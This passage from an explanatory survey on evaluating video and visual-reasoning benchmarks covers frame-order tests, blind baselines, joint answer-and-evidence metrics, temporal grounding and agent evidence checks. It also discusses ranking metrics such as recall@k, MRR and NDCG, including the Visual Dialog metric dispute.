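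Rahman used TempCompass, a benchmark built to test understanding of time, and two families of open models, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Type of question | Several frames: Molmo2 | Several frames: Qwen3-VL | Order: Molmo2 | Order: Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in an object | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
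| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Type of action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All questions | 22 | 21 | 17 | 15 |

Questions about speed require several frames, but the order of the frames hardly matters. Questions about the type of action require neither several frames nor their order, and the models got about half of them right with blank frames, against a chance level of 29%. An average over the whole benchmark hides these differences.

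Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, ran a similar ladder with sixteen open models on 600 questions from Video-MME. Frame order added almost nothing, and most of the gain from the video came from having a variety of frames. This doesn't contradict Rahman's results, because Video-MME is a general benchmark. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) uses it as a control, on the grounds that it is not very sensitive to time.

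Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger audit. On the 51 benchmarks where they shuffled the frames, the model kept a median of 96% of its accuracy. Of the 18 audited benchmarks that claim to test time, they found no shortcut in 10, but in 6 the answer options alone provided one.

A small loss from shuffling can mean that the questions don't need the order, or that the model ignores it. *INFACT* (2026) contains questions for which order matters, and it measures how often a model's correct answers change when the frames are shuffled or reversed. On questions about facts, several open models never changed their answers and scored 0, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.337 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.719. A researcher who tested only a model that scored 0 would wrongly conclude that these questions don't depend on order. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) runs the same risk by using GPT-4o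 and Gemini to separate questions that need order from those that don't, and it acknowledges that this may introduce bias.

Many good questions about video don't depend on the order of the frames. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests whether models notice very brief events. Shuffling the frames lowered three open models' scores by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points, while removing the frames that showed the event lowered them by 15.0, 7.7 and 10.7 points on a smaller set of questions. Shuffling did not lower scores on questions about whether an event was visible at all. Low sensitivity to order is a flaw only if the benchmark's builders present the score as a measure of reasoning about time.

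### Two models with the same score

Even when a question does depend on the order of the frames, accuracy doesn't show how a model works out that order. Models usually receive it in two forms, the sequence in which the frames arrive and a position number attached to each frame. These always match in ordinary use, but Rahman made them conflict by feeding in the frames from last to first with their original numbers.

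Suppose the background in a clip changes from pink to blue. In the altered version, the frames run from blue to pink, but pink still comes first according to the numbers. Qwen3-VL answers that the background changes from blue to pink, matching the frames, while Molmo2 answers that it changes from pink to blue, matching the numbers.

Rahman checks each answer against both the original event and the reversed one. Accuracy on the original event alone wouldn't distinguish a model that followed the reversed frames from one that was confused, since both would do badly. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter versions on questions about direction of movement, where chance is 25%.

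| Input and answer | Qwen3-VL | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and numbers both reversed: gives the reversed event | 79% | 60% |
| Only the frames reversed: gives the reversed event | 65% | 8% |
| Only the frames reversed: gives the original event | 5% | 67% |

Molmo2 can describe a backwards video correctly when the numbers are reversed too, so reversing the numbers alone reverses its answer. The two models score similarly on TempCompass and gain about the same from seeing several frames, so neither the score nor the gain shows the difference between them.

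Reading order from the frame numbers is legitimate, since they are right in a normal video. The test input is artificial, and Rahman doesn't treat the result as an estimate of how often models fail in practice. Relying on the numbers would matter if, for example, a faulty program numbered the frames wrongly. Rahman tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

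Rahman's control test is more relevant to ordinary benchmarks. It used 95 clips that really run backwards, with frames and numbers in agreement. Six of the seven models tended to describe the event as running forwards. Between 59% and 75% of their mistakes were the forward answer, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Shown a construction video in reverse, which looks like a demolition, they answered that the building was going up. Nearly all benchmark videos run forwards, so this habit would usually produce the right answer and inflate the score on questions about order.

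### How many questions need particular frames?

*TEMPCORE* (Ok and Lee, 2025) counts the questions that need both the video and particular parts of it. For each question, an image-text model ranks the frames by how well they match the question and its correct answer. Eight small vision-language models then answer it twice, once with the 32 best-matching frames and once with the 32 worst.

If five of the eight models answer a question correctly with the best-matching frames and two do with the worst-matching frames, the question's sensitivity is (5 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.375. A question counts as sensitive if this number is above 0.15 or below −0.15, which requires a difference of at least two models. Negative values count because the frames that match the words best sometimes mislead the models. Ok and Lee also ran all the questions with a grey image instead of frames and set aside the questions that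 at least half of the models got right.

| Benchmark | Answerable without frames | Need the video but not particular frames | Need both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 33.4% | 61.0% | 5.5% |
| NExT-QA | 37.0% | 55.7% | 7.3% |
| EgoSchema | 20.2% | 60.6% | 19.2% |
| LongVideoBench | 36.6% | 43.9% | 19.5% |
| Video-MME | 31.3% | 43.0% | 25.6% |
| MLVU | 35.6% | 33.4% | 31.0% |

The last column is not a count of the questions that require reasoning about time, and Ok and Lee don't present it as one. In a short clip, almost any 32 frames show the whole event, so a question about the order of two actions may not count as sensitive. This helps explain why MVBench and NExT-QA, which use short clips, have the lowest figures. A question that all eight models get wrong with both sets of frames also has a sensitivity of zero, so testing stronger models might reveal more sensitive questions.

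Ok and Lee conclude that the benchmarks remain valid, because recognising objects and scenes is also useful, but that researchers should report performance on time-dependent questions separately.

### What the video still adds

In the OnDeck audit, Gemini 3.6 Flash kept an average of 29% of its above-chance score when the video was missing. Shuffling the options or replacing their letters with numbers changed its accuracy by no more than 1.3 points on any benchmark, which suggests that the position and label of the right answer don't matter much.

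That result may not hold for smaller models. When Song and colleagues put the options in eight different orders, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B typically varied by 5 points. On a typical benchmark, the model changed its answer on 37% of the questions. Accuracy can stay fairly stable while many individual answers change, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

Errors in the answer key don't explain the blind scores either. Piercy and colleagues had 34 annotators answer all the LVBench questions again. They removed 19 questions that nobody could answer and changed the correct answer in 20.5% of the remaining 1,530, mostly by rewording it. The key moved to another of the original options in only 94 questions. With the corrected key, Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 84.1% to 84.9% with the video and from 40.7% to 41.8% without it, so the gap hardly changed.

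Song and colleagues tried to build a benchmark without these shortcuts by removing questions that small models could answer from the text, a single frame or shuffled frames. They kept 840 of the hardest questions that remained. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 79.3% of these right when it could use tools to inspect the videos, and 18.7% without the video. Human volunteers got 55.0% with the video and 17.5% without it. Qwen3-VL-8B got only 1.4% without the video, but it had done much of the screening, so questions it could answer that way had already been removed.

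## Does a right answer show that the model had the right reason?

A model can need the video to answer a question, use it, and still reach the right answer for the wrong reason, like the one that misidentified the kettle as a jug of cold water. These hidden errors matter most in temporal explanation, which tests the model's account of what happened.

Many benchmarks therefore require support along with the answer, such as a reason, a stretch of the video or a list of steps. A joint metric gives credit only if both the answer and its support are right.

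### Choosing the reason from a list

In *VCR*, the benchmark of film stills, a model picks one of four answers and then one of four rationales, which are sentences saying why the answer is right. *From Recognition to Cognition* reports answer accuracy, rationale accuracy and a joint score. For rationale accuracy, the model receives the question and the correct answer. Answer accuracy and rationale accuracy each have a chance level of 25%. The joint score counts the questions on which both choices are right, so its chance level is 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%.

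The models below are from 2018 and long out of date, but their results show how the three scores relate. The last column is the product of the first two.

| | Answer | Rationale | Both | Answer × rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, without the picture | 53.9% | 64.5% | 35.0% | 34.8% |
| R2C, the builders' own model | 65.1% | 67.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| People | 91.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% | 84.6% |

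R2C chose a wrong rationale for about a third of the questions it had answered correctly. For one still, it correctly predicted that somebody was about to say how cute another person's children are. The right rationale was that the other person seemed to be showing a photo of the children. R2C instead chose one about a crib in the room, though there was no crib.

If getting the answer right were unrelated to getting the rationale right, the joint score would equal the product of the answer and rationale scores. It is within half a point of that product in every row, so knowing that an answer is right barely helps predict whether the rationale will be right. This is probably because different systems or people handled the two steps. The researchers trained each model separately for each step, and for the human scores, one group of five workers chose the answers and another group chose the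 rationales. The joint score therefore doesn't show that any model or person based an answer on the rationale paired with it.

*Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) raised the related objection that the rationale step receives the correct answer even when the model chose a wrong one. It proposed passing on the model's own answer instead. *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024) still describes the original arrangement as the default. Supplying the correct answer gives the model a hint, which can inflate the rationale score. It can't inflate the joint score in the same way, because that score counts only questions on which the model's own answer was correct.

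In an example from *Cognitive Visual Commonsense Reasoning Using Dynamic Working Memory* (2021), the model answered that a man was afraid of being seen, then chose the rationale that the building was on fire and he was vulnerable to it. The rationale was correct, but it supported an answer the model hadn't given, so it counts toward the rationale score but not the joint score.

The chance level of 6.25% is also too low a baseline for a model that already answers well. R2C would have scored 65.1 ÷ 4 = 16.3% even if it had picked its rationales at random.

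### Rating a reason that the model writes

Choosing a rationale is easier than producing one. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) has models write explanations and people rate them, on three datasets including *VCR*. Each rater first answers the question, and the researchers discard the rating if that answer is wrong. The rater then says whether the explanation justifies the answer. "Yes" scores 1, "weak yes" ⅔, "weak no" ⅓ and "no" 0, and the researchers average the scores from three raters.

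The scheme has three scores. The task score is the model's accuracy. The explanation score is the average rating of its explanations for questions it answered correctly, estimated from a sample of 300. The overall score is the product of the two, which is equivalent to averaging the explanation ratings over all questions, with a zero for each wrong answer.

On *VCR*, the best of the four models had a task score of 69.8, an explanation score of 65.1 and an overall score of 45.5. These results are also dated, but they still help in interpreting the overall score. Explanations written by people scored only 77.3, so a model with perfect answers and human-quality explanations would reach about 77 overall. That makes 77 a better reference point than 100 for the 45.5.

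Multiplying average answer accuracy by the average explanation score works only because the explanation average leaves out questions the model got wrong. Suppose two models each answer one of two questions correctly and find the evidence for one. Model A does both on the same question, while model B finds the evidence only for the question it got wrong. If both averages covered all questions, each model would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *EG-VQA* (2026), a benchmark that scores video answers together with their evidence, avoids this by combining the two scores for each question before averaging. Model A would then get 0.5 and model B would get 0.

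A harder problem is that several explanations can be valid. In an example from Kayser and colleagues, one person may say a girl is happy because she has a big smile, and another because her team has just scored. Their human raters could accept both reasons, but a comparison with a single reference answer would count one of them as wrong. The usual text metrics agree only weakly with the raters.

Using a model judge doesn't remove the problem if the judge must compare the reasoning with a reference. In *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026), a judge gives written reasoning 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well it matches a single reference chain of reasoning. Paraphrases are fine, but reasoning that cites the goal is not a paraphrase of a reference that cites the smile.

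*Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (2026) includes a more forgiving test, where the judge decides whether the answer follows from the model's written reasoning alone, so any sound explanation can pass. The same rubric separately counts claims that the reference evidence doesn't support as hallucinations, so a true detail that the annotators left out may still count against the model.

Human ratings have a weakness too, because raters can reward explanations for being convincing. One of the four models in *e-ViL*, RVT, received little more than a list of the objects in the picture. Its explanations still averaged 62.8, higher than those of two models with fuller access to the image, which averaged 60.1 and 59.2. Kayser and colleagues attribute this to RVT's language model, which had learned to write persuasive explanations without relying much on the picture.

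### Pointing to the right moment

Instead of asking why, a benchmark can ask where in the video the answer is. The model names a start and an end time, and a program compares this span with one that annotators marked. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = time covered by both spans ÷ time covered by at least one

Suppose the annotators marked seconds 20 to 40. If the model predicts 24 to 44, the two spans share 16 seconds and together cover 24, so the IoU is 0.67. If it predicts 30 to 50, they share 10 seconds and cover 30, so the IoU is 0.33. Predicting the whole of a 100-second video gives 0.2, so a model can't pass a strict threshold that way.

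*ReXTime* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) applies this to questions whose answer lies in a different part of the video from the event they ask about. One question asks how to cut a tomato efficiently, and the answer is in an earlier scene where somebody sharpens the knife on a plate. The joint metric counts an answer only if it is right and the model's span has an IoU of at least 0.5. The results are from 300 questions with four options each.

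| | Right answers | Right answers with IoU ≥ 0.5 | Share that keeps credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 28.7% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.7% | 13.7% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 18.3% | 27% |
| GPT-4V | 63.3% | 16.7% | 26% |
| Reka Core | 59.7% | 17.0% | 28% |
| People | 88.0% | 58.5% | 67% |

The models' ranking changes as well as their scores. Claude 3 Opus falls from second place to last, and Reka Core rises from last to third.

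Unlike in *VCR*, the answer and its support go together to some extent. GPT-4o's span was good enough on 39% of the questions it answered correctly but on only 20% of those it got wrong. This gap would be expected if finding the right moment helped the model answer, but it may also arise because some questions are harder on both tasks.

The human row gives reason to be cautious about the spans themselves. People lost a third of their credit, and over all questions their spans reached an IoU of 0.5 only 62.9% of the time. An event rarely has an exact beginning. "Making tea" could start when the woman picks up the kettle or when she turns on the tap. For two spans of equal length, the IoU drops below 0.5 once one is shifted by more than a third of that length, which is nearly seven seconds for a 20-second event and one second for a 3-second event.

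Chen and colleagues had annotators mark the spans again because the original timestamps were unreliable, but they acknowledge that errors remain. They also allow only one continuous span, even if the evidence lies in two places. It is therefore better to compare GPT-4o's 28.7% with the human score of 58.5% than with 100%.

### How strict should the check be?

Later benchmarks score more of the reasoning, but their requirements vary widely. *VCR-Bench* (2025), which is unrelated to *VCR*, uses a model as a judge to match written steps to reference steps. *VideoVera* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) was designed to check reasoning without a judge. Its program builds questions about routes, directions and the order of events from existing annotations, and derives the required steps from the same data. For example, if a question asks which action came right after another, the model must state the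 action in the question, the neighbouring action, and whether it came before or after. Two people reviewed 800 examples and found 97.4% valid.

Joint accuracy in *VideoVera* requires the right answer and every step in the right order, with none missing or added. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 47.8% of the questions correctly and gave 53.0% of the individual steps, but its joint accuracy was 19.1%.

*VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements one at a time. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the right answer to 24.8% of 500 hard questions. When it also had to name the right time span, with an IoU above 0.3, it scored 14.2%. When it had to draw boxes around the right objects as well, it scored 1.8%, or nine questions. On a sample of 50 questions, people scored 67.6%, 63.5% and 55.8% at the same three levels, so a careful viewer can find the annotated evidence. The highest score a model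 could get at the last level is 64%, because only 320 of the 500 questions have both spans and boxes, and the others count as failures.

As a third check, *EgoCoT-Bench* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to rate written reasoning about first-person videos and to flag right answers whose reasoning is unsound. For GPT-5.2 the rate of such answers was only 4.3%, though its reasoning averaged just 2.85 out of 5. *CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is far stricter. It asks why something happened in a short video and requires the model to locate each link in the causal chain with times and bounding boxes.

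One small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, took all four tests.

| Benchmark | Support required beside the answer | Right answers | Share that keeps credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoCoT-Bench | Written reasoning that a model judge doesn't reject | 64.1% | over 90% |
| VideoVera | The exact list of steps | 38.1% | 30% |
| VideoZeroBench | The time span | 9.8% | 2% |
| CaST-Bench | Times and boxes for the causal chain | 41.0% | 1% |

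The videos and questions differ, but a spread this large must come partly from differences between the checks. None of these figures can safely be quoted as the share of the model's answers that were lucky.

*CaST-Bench* calls a right answer "spurious" if its boxes are badly placed, which is too strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, but 42.3% of all questions were scored as spurious and only 7.6% as faithful. Without the video, it answered only 23.1% correctly, so more than half of its right answers seem to have depended on the video. Many of the answers scored as spurious must therefore have failed because the model drew the boxes badly. The stricter score is still useful for comparing models, since GPT-5 had fewer right answers (46.3%) but more faithful ones (12.7%).

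### Did the agent find any evidence?

Agents that search a long video leave a record of every clip they retrieved and every description they read, so a benchmark can check the answer against that record instead of asking the model to justify its answer. In *VideoSEAL*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count how many right answers fail each of two checks. The first is whether any clip the agent retrieved overlaps the annotated interval. The second is whether a model judge finds that the record supports the answer. The results below are for LVBench, a benchmark of very long videos.

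| Agent | Right answers that missed the annotated interval | Right answers that the record doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| LongVT | 88.9% | 70.8% |
| VideoAgent | 83.8% | 47.1% |
| Video-MTR | 83.3% | 62.1% |
| VideoMind | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| DrVideo | 54.7% | 41.4% |
| Ego-R1 | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| VideoSEAL | 40.6% | 11.3% |

For at least 37% of VideoAgent's right answers, the agent missed the annotated interval but the judge still found support in the record. Either the evidence also appears elsewhere in the video or the judge is lenient, so the two columns can't both be taken at face value.

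Precise retrieval can also fail the overlap test, even though the IoU threshold is only 0.05. An agent that inspects the decisive 16 seconds of a ten-minute annotated interval gets an IoU of 0.027 and fails, while one that retrieves ten minutes around a 30-second event passes.

Qiu and colleagues attribute unsupported answers to having one agent both search for evidence and write the final answer. As the record grows, such an agent reaches the right part of the video no more often, but the record supports its answers less and less. VideoSEAL uses one model to search and a second, the inspector, to answer. The inspector sees only the question and the submitted clips, and may answer only when it judges the clips sufficient. With the same training, splitting the work this way raised accuracy from 48.2% to 54.1%.

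VideoSEAL's low 11.3% is probably due in part to the design of the check. The inspector's reply, which contains a proposed answer, goes into the record, so the judge has an explicit statement to find.

The inspector also sometimes accepts a wrong clip and still answers correctly. When Qiu and colleagues gave it random 16-second clips from outside the annotated interval, it declined to answer 75.8% of the time. When it did answer, it was right 61.1% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

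### Did the answer depend on the evidence?

A model that gives the right answer and the right time span may not have used that span to reach the answer. *VideoZeroBench* asks for the answer in one prompt and the times in another, so its score shows only that the model can do both.

In *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026) took questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly on four benchmarks, including *ReXTime*, and deleted the annotated span from each video. The model still got about 90% of them right, only slightly fewer than when they deleted a random stretch of the same length. Some questions could be answered from the text, and for others the video contained further clues outside the span. For this model, at least, most of the annotated spans weren't needed to answer correctly.

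They then built a benchmark, ReliaNeedle, by inserting a short clip into an unrelated video and writing a question whose answer appeared only in the clip. When they deleted the clip, the model's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

Their metric, ReGAP, asks how much a model's confidence in its answer falls when the span it named itself is missing. It needs no annotated spans, so their arbitrariness can't affect it. Confidence *p* is first turned into log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), called the logit, and then:

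ReGAP = (logit without a random stretch − logit without the named span) ÷ usual size of the logit with the full video

The numerator and denominator are each averaged over all questions. Suppose a model is 90% confident with the full video and also when a random stretch is missing. If its confidence stays at 90% when the model's own span is deleted, ReGAP is 0. If it falls to 75%, ReGAP is 0.5, and if it falls to 50%, ReGAP is 1.

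These are some ReliaNeedle results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and four models that other researchers built from it by training it to name spans.

| Model | Accuracy | Spans with IoU ≥ 0.3 | ReGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 46.0% | 0.60 |
| Video-o3 | 67.3% | 64.7% | 0.61 |
| VisionCoach | 65.8% | 62.3% | 0.47 |
| Open-o3-Video | 66.8% | 42.9% | 0.27 |
| Video-Thinker | 54.1% | 17.5% | −0.01 |

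VisionCoach has higher accuracy than its starting model and names spans with better IoU, but its answers depend less on those spans, as measured by ReGAP. Of the ten span-naming models that Shu and colleagues tested, all except Video-o3 had a lower ReGAP than their starting model. Calculating ReGAP requires the model's probability for each option, which outsiders often can't obtain for closed models.

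A model's written reasons may not be its real reasons either, because it can write them after choosing an answer. Kayser and colleagues left this question open in 2021, and Ma and colleagues say their program checks the steps a model writes but can't establish whether those steps reflect its internal reasoning.

Ma and colleagues measured how easily a model can work backwards from an answer to the steps. They trained a model on their own data, gave it back the answers it had chosen earlier, and asked for the steps again without the video. On questions it had answered correctly, it produced the exact list of steps 36.4% of the time, compared with 44.4% when it had the video. So the model could produce most of the correct lists without the video.

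The exception was a set of 150 steps from questions about the shape of a route. Several of these questions had the same wording and answer, but the camera moved differently in each video. The model got 45 of the steps right with the video and none without it. Steps like these are the ones worth scoring, because a model can't work them out from the question and answer.

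## What do recall@k and rank metrics reward, and what do they miss?

In a retrieval task, a model gives a score to every answer in the candidate pool and sorts the pool from likeliest to least likely. The position of the right answer in that list is its rank, so a rank of 1 is best. Researchers call each question a query, and they summarise the ranks over many queries in several ways:

- Recall@k is the share of queries for which the right answer is among the first *k*. Top-k accuracy is the same quantity when each query has one right answer. When a query has several, recall@k is usually the share of them that appear in the first *k*, averaged over queries.
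- Mean rank is the average of the ranks, and median rank is the middle one. Lower is better for both.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 ÷ rank. First place earns 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1.

Which of two models scores better can depend on the metric. Suppose models A and B each rank a pool of 100 answers for five queries. Model A ranks the right answer first four times and last once, while model B ranks it fifth every time.

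| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 1, 1, 1, 1, 100 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | |
| Mean rank | 20.8 | 5 | B |
| Median rank | 1 | 5 | A |
| Recall@1 | 80% | 0% | A |
| Recall@5 | 80% | 100% | B |
| MRR | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |

Model A's single miss accounts for 100 of the 104 in its rank total. If the miss had come at rank 20 instead, A's mean rank would have been 4.8 and A would have beaten B on that metric too. Recall@1 has the opposite weakness because it scores rank 5 and rank 100 the same. Which model is more useful depends on how many answers will be used, so model A is better for a robot that acts on the first answer and model B for a person who reads through five suggestions.

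### Scores depend on the size of the pool

A model that sorts a pool of *N* answers at random has a recall@k of *k* ÷ *N* and a mean rank of about *N* ÷ 2. Its recall@10 is therefore 10% with a pool of 100 and 1% with a pool of 1,000.

Correcting for chance, as with accuracy, doesn't make scores from different pools comparable. Suppose a model scores a random wrong answer above the right one once in a thousand times. In a pool of 100, the right answer comes first if it beats the 99 others, which happens 0.999⁹⁹ = 91% of the time. In a pool of 1,000 it has to beat 999, and the same model's recall@1 falls to 37%. Chance is close to zero in both cases, so correcting for it barely changes either score. This is one reason not to compare the best model's 38.7% on *VisualCOMET*, which has 50 candidates, with a score from a pool of 1,000.

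### The Visual Dialog dispute

An argument about Visual Dialog centred on a disagreement between mean rank and recall@1. In this 2017 benchmark, a model receives a picture, the conversation about it so far and a new question, then ranks 100 candidate answers. The builders chose ranking because they didn't trust BLEU and similar metrics to grade free answers in a conversation. The candidates include the answer a person gave in the recorded conversation, answers close to it in meaning, popular answers and random ones.

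In *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018) tried canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from 1936. They represented each question and answer as the average of its word vectors, lists of 300 numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. The method transforms these averages so that each question correlates as strongly as possible with its own answer, then ranks the 100 candidate answers to a new question by their correlation with it. It uses neither the picture nor the earlier conversation. Training took two seconds on an ordinary processor, and the method has about 180,000 parameters, compared with 17 to 24 million for the neural networks of the time.

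A method with no access to the image had a mean rank of 16.21, slightly better than the 16.79 of one of the benchmark builders' own networks, which used all the inputs. Two other networks did better, at 14.23 and 14.43, but a method that lacked the image should not have come that close.

In *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"*, Das, Parikh and Batra (2019), three of the benchmark's builders, accused the Oxford group of picking the one metric on which the method looked good. The table has some figures from their response.

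| Method | Input | Mean rank | Recall@1 | Recall@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation method | Question | 16.21 | 16.8% | 58.1% | 0.30 |
| Preference for common answers | None | 26.50 | 23.6% | 53.2% | 0.37 |
| Builders' simpler network | Question | 17.89 | 39.8% | 66.3% | 0.50 |
| Builders' larger network | Question, picture, conversation | 16.79 | 42.3% | 68.2% | 0.52 |

On recall@1, the correlation method is far behind the networks and also behind a baseline that only favours answers common in the training data.

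The recall scores also show where the good mean rank came from. The larger network left the recorded answer outside its top ten on 32% of the questions. For its mean rank to be 16.79, those answers must have ranked about 46th to 49th on average, not much better than random ordering. The correlation method missed the top ten more often, on 42% of the questions, but when it did, it ranked the recorded answer about 32nd to 35th on average. So the network was like model A in the example above, and the correlation method was more like model B.

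Massiceti and colleagues replied that a low recall score did not prove that the method's answers were bad. They looked for cases in which it ranked the recorded answer poorly. In one, the question was "Does she have long hair?" and the method ranked the recorded answer, "No", 41st. Its first three choices were "No, it is short hair", "Short" and "No it's short". If many candidates mean the same thing, their order is arbitrary, and recall@1 mostly measures whether a model guesses the exact phrase one person used.

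To support this, they reported that for 87% of the questions, the recorded answer was in the group of candidates that correlated best with the question. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlation measures how well an answer suits the question and doesn't depend on the picture. For example, "yes" and "no" both suit a question about whether someone has long hair, but only one is true of the picture.

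The Oxford group showed that mean rank, one of the benchmark's official metrics, could barely tell a blind method from a trained network. The builders showed that the blind method was much worse at putting the recorded answer first, so the two were nearly equal only on mean rank. The builders' own table also supports the broader worry that the data let a network do well without the picture or conversation, which no choice of metric would fix. With the question alone, the simpler network had a recall@1 of 39.8%, and adding the picture and conversation raised it to only 41.8%.

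### Several right answers, some more right than others

By then the builders had already changed the main metric. A program had assembled the candidate pools, so the same pool could contain both "yes" and "yeah", with only one of them counted as right. They therefore asked four people to judge each of the 100 candidates for every question in the test set. An answer's relevance is the share of the four who accepted it, and normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) turns these values into a score:

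DCG = sum over the first *K* places of relevance ÷ log₂(place + 1)

NDCG = DCG ÷ the DCG of the best possible order

On Visual Dialog, *K* is the number of candidates that at least one person accepted. Suppose the question is "Is the kettle on?" and the recorded answer is "yes". All four people accept "yes" and "yeah", and two accept "I think so". The relevances are 1, 1 and 0.5, and *K* is 3. The best possible DCG is 1 + 0.63 + 0.25 = 1.88.

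| | First three answers | Recall@1 | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | yes, no, three | 100% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Model D | yeah, I think so, yes | 0% | 1.82 | 0.97 |

Model C gets full marks on recall@1 even though it ranks "no" and "three" above "yeah". Model D scores higher than model C on NDCG because its first three answers are all acceptable.

If paraphrases alone had caused the correlation method's low recall, it should have benefited from this change. However, its NDCG was about 0.35, while three of the builders' networks scored between 0.51 and 0.53. Some of its highly ranked answers were good ones that recall@1 had not counted, but many must have been wrong.

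NDCG also has problems, starting with the relevance judgements. In *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue*, Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) found that no annotator accepted the recorded answer in 21% of the annotated validation questions, and that no candidate had every annotator's approval in 18%. They also estimated, from correlations between answers, that a typical pool holds about 12 feasible answers. Swapping two answers with the same relevance leaves NDCG unchanged, so they overstate the problem when they argue that NDCG assumes a single best order even when several answers are equally good. Their objection does apply when one annotator's carelessness leaves "yeah" with a relevance of 0.75 and "yes" with 1, which can easily happen with only four or five judges.

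Collecting judgements is also expensive. Only one question per picture has them, so the score leaves out most of each conversation.

### Several plausible futures

Ranking suits temporal prediction because several futures may be plausible, as Furnari, Battiato and Farinella (2018) argued for first-person video in *Leveraging Uncertainty to Rethink Loss Functions and Evaluation Measures*. On the EPIC-KITCHENS benchmarks, a model receives footage of somebody cooking that stops one second before the next action, and it ranks every combination of verb and noun in the dataset. Researchers have often scored these rankings by top-5 accuracy.

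In a kitchen, a few actions make up much of what people do, so a model can get high top-5 accuracy by always listing them. Furnari and Farinella define class-mean top-5 recall, which addresses this. For each action, they take the clips in which it came next and calculate the share in which the model listed it among its five guesses. They then average these shares over all actions, as macro-F1 averages over classes.

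*Streaming egocentric action anticipation* (2023) tests top-5 accuracy and class-mean recall with baselines that ignore the video. One always predicts the most common actions, and another draws actions at random in proportion to their frequency in training. Both score very high on top-5 accuracy and low on class-mean recall. For example, EPIC-KITCHENS-100 has 97 verbs, so always predicting the same five gives a recall of 100% for those five and 0% for the other 92. If every verb occurs in the test clips, the class mean is 5 ÷ 97 = 5.2%, however common the five are.

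The choice also changes how trained models rank. These results are for whole actions on the same benchmark, and the models are several years old.

| Model | Top-5 accuracy | Class-mean top-5 recall |
|---|---|---|
| RULSTM | 36.5% | 14.0% |
| SlowFast | 29.5% | 9.9% |
| LSTM | 27.4% | 12.5% |

SlowFast has higher accuracy than the LSTM but a lower class mean, presumably because it does better on the frequent actions and worse on the rare ones. But the class mean gives an action with one test clip the same weight as an action with several hundred, so a few lucky guesses on rare actions can change the score.

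Neither metric scores the other four guesses. In the tea example, a model that lists pouring the water along with feeding a horse, driving a car, playing the piano and mowing the lawn gets the same credit as one that lists pouring the water and fetching the milk. A sensible list that leaves out what the woman did gets no credit.

The usual test also ignores how long a model takes to make a prediction, which is about 0.7 seconds for RULSTM. When the 2023 paper gave each model only the footage it would have had time to process, RULSTM's class mean on the older EPIC-KITCHENS-55 fell from 14.8% to 11.4%. The LSTM, which runs in 0.03 seconds, fell only from 12.4% to 12.2% and overtook RULSTM.

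### Ranking guesses about a picture

Commonsense inference raises the same difficulty, since a picture supports many guesses. For *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (2022), Hessel, Hwang and colleagues asked people to mark a clue in an image and write what they inferred from it. One person inferred from nametags that the people in the picture didn't know each other. The resulting benchmark, Sherlock, has 363,000 inferences about 103,000 images.

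In its retrieval task, the model gets an image with one region marked and ranks about 1,000 inferences. One was written about that region, and the rest are drawn at random from the whole collection.

| | Mean rank | Right inference ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 495.4 | 0.1% |
| Position and size of the region only | 257.5 | 1.3% |
| LXMERT | 51.1 | 14.9% |
| UNITER | 40.4 | 19.8% |
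| CLIP, best version | 16.4 | 33.4% |

The second row is a kind of blind baseline, since the model received a blank image with only the region's outline. It still cut the mean rank almost in half. The shape and position of a region must be related to the inferences people write, perhaps because a small box high in the picture is often a sign. Recall@1 hardly changed, so mean rank is the metric that a shortcut can inflate here, as it was on Visual Dialog.

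The main weakness of the task is that the pool contains plausible answers that count as wrong, known as false negatives. One of Sherlock's inferences, "There is a business nearby", would fit many street photographs. The recorded inference may not be the best one either. Sherlock's annotators rated 31% of their own inferences as definitely true, 51% as likely and 18% as only possible. A model that reasonably ranks a safer inference above one rated only possible loses credit.

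Hessel and colleagues therefore added a comparison task. For each of 472 test images, they collected ten inferences that a good model had scored above the one recorded for that image. Two people rated each inference from 1 to 3 for plausibility. The metric is how often the model being tested orders pairs of inferences with different ratings the same way the raters did, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

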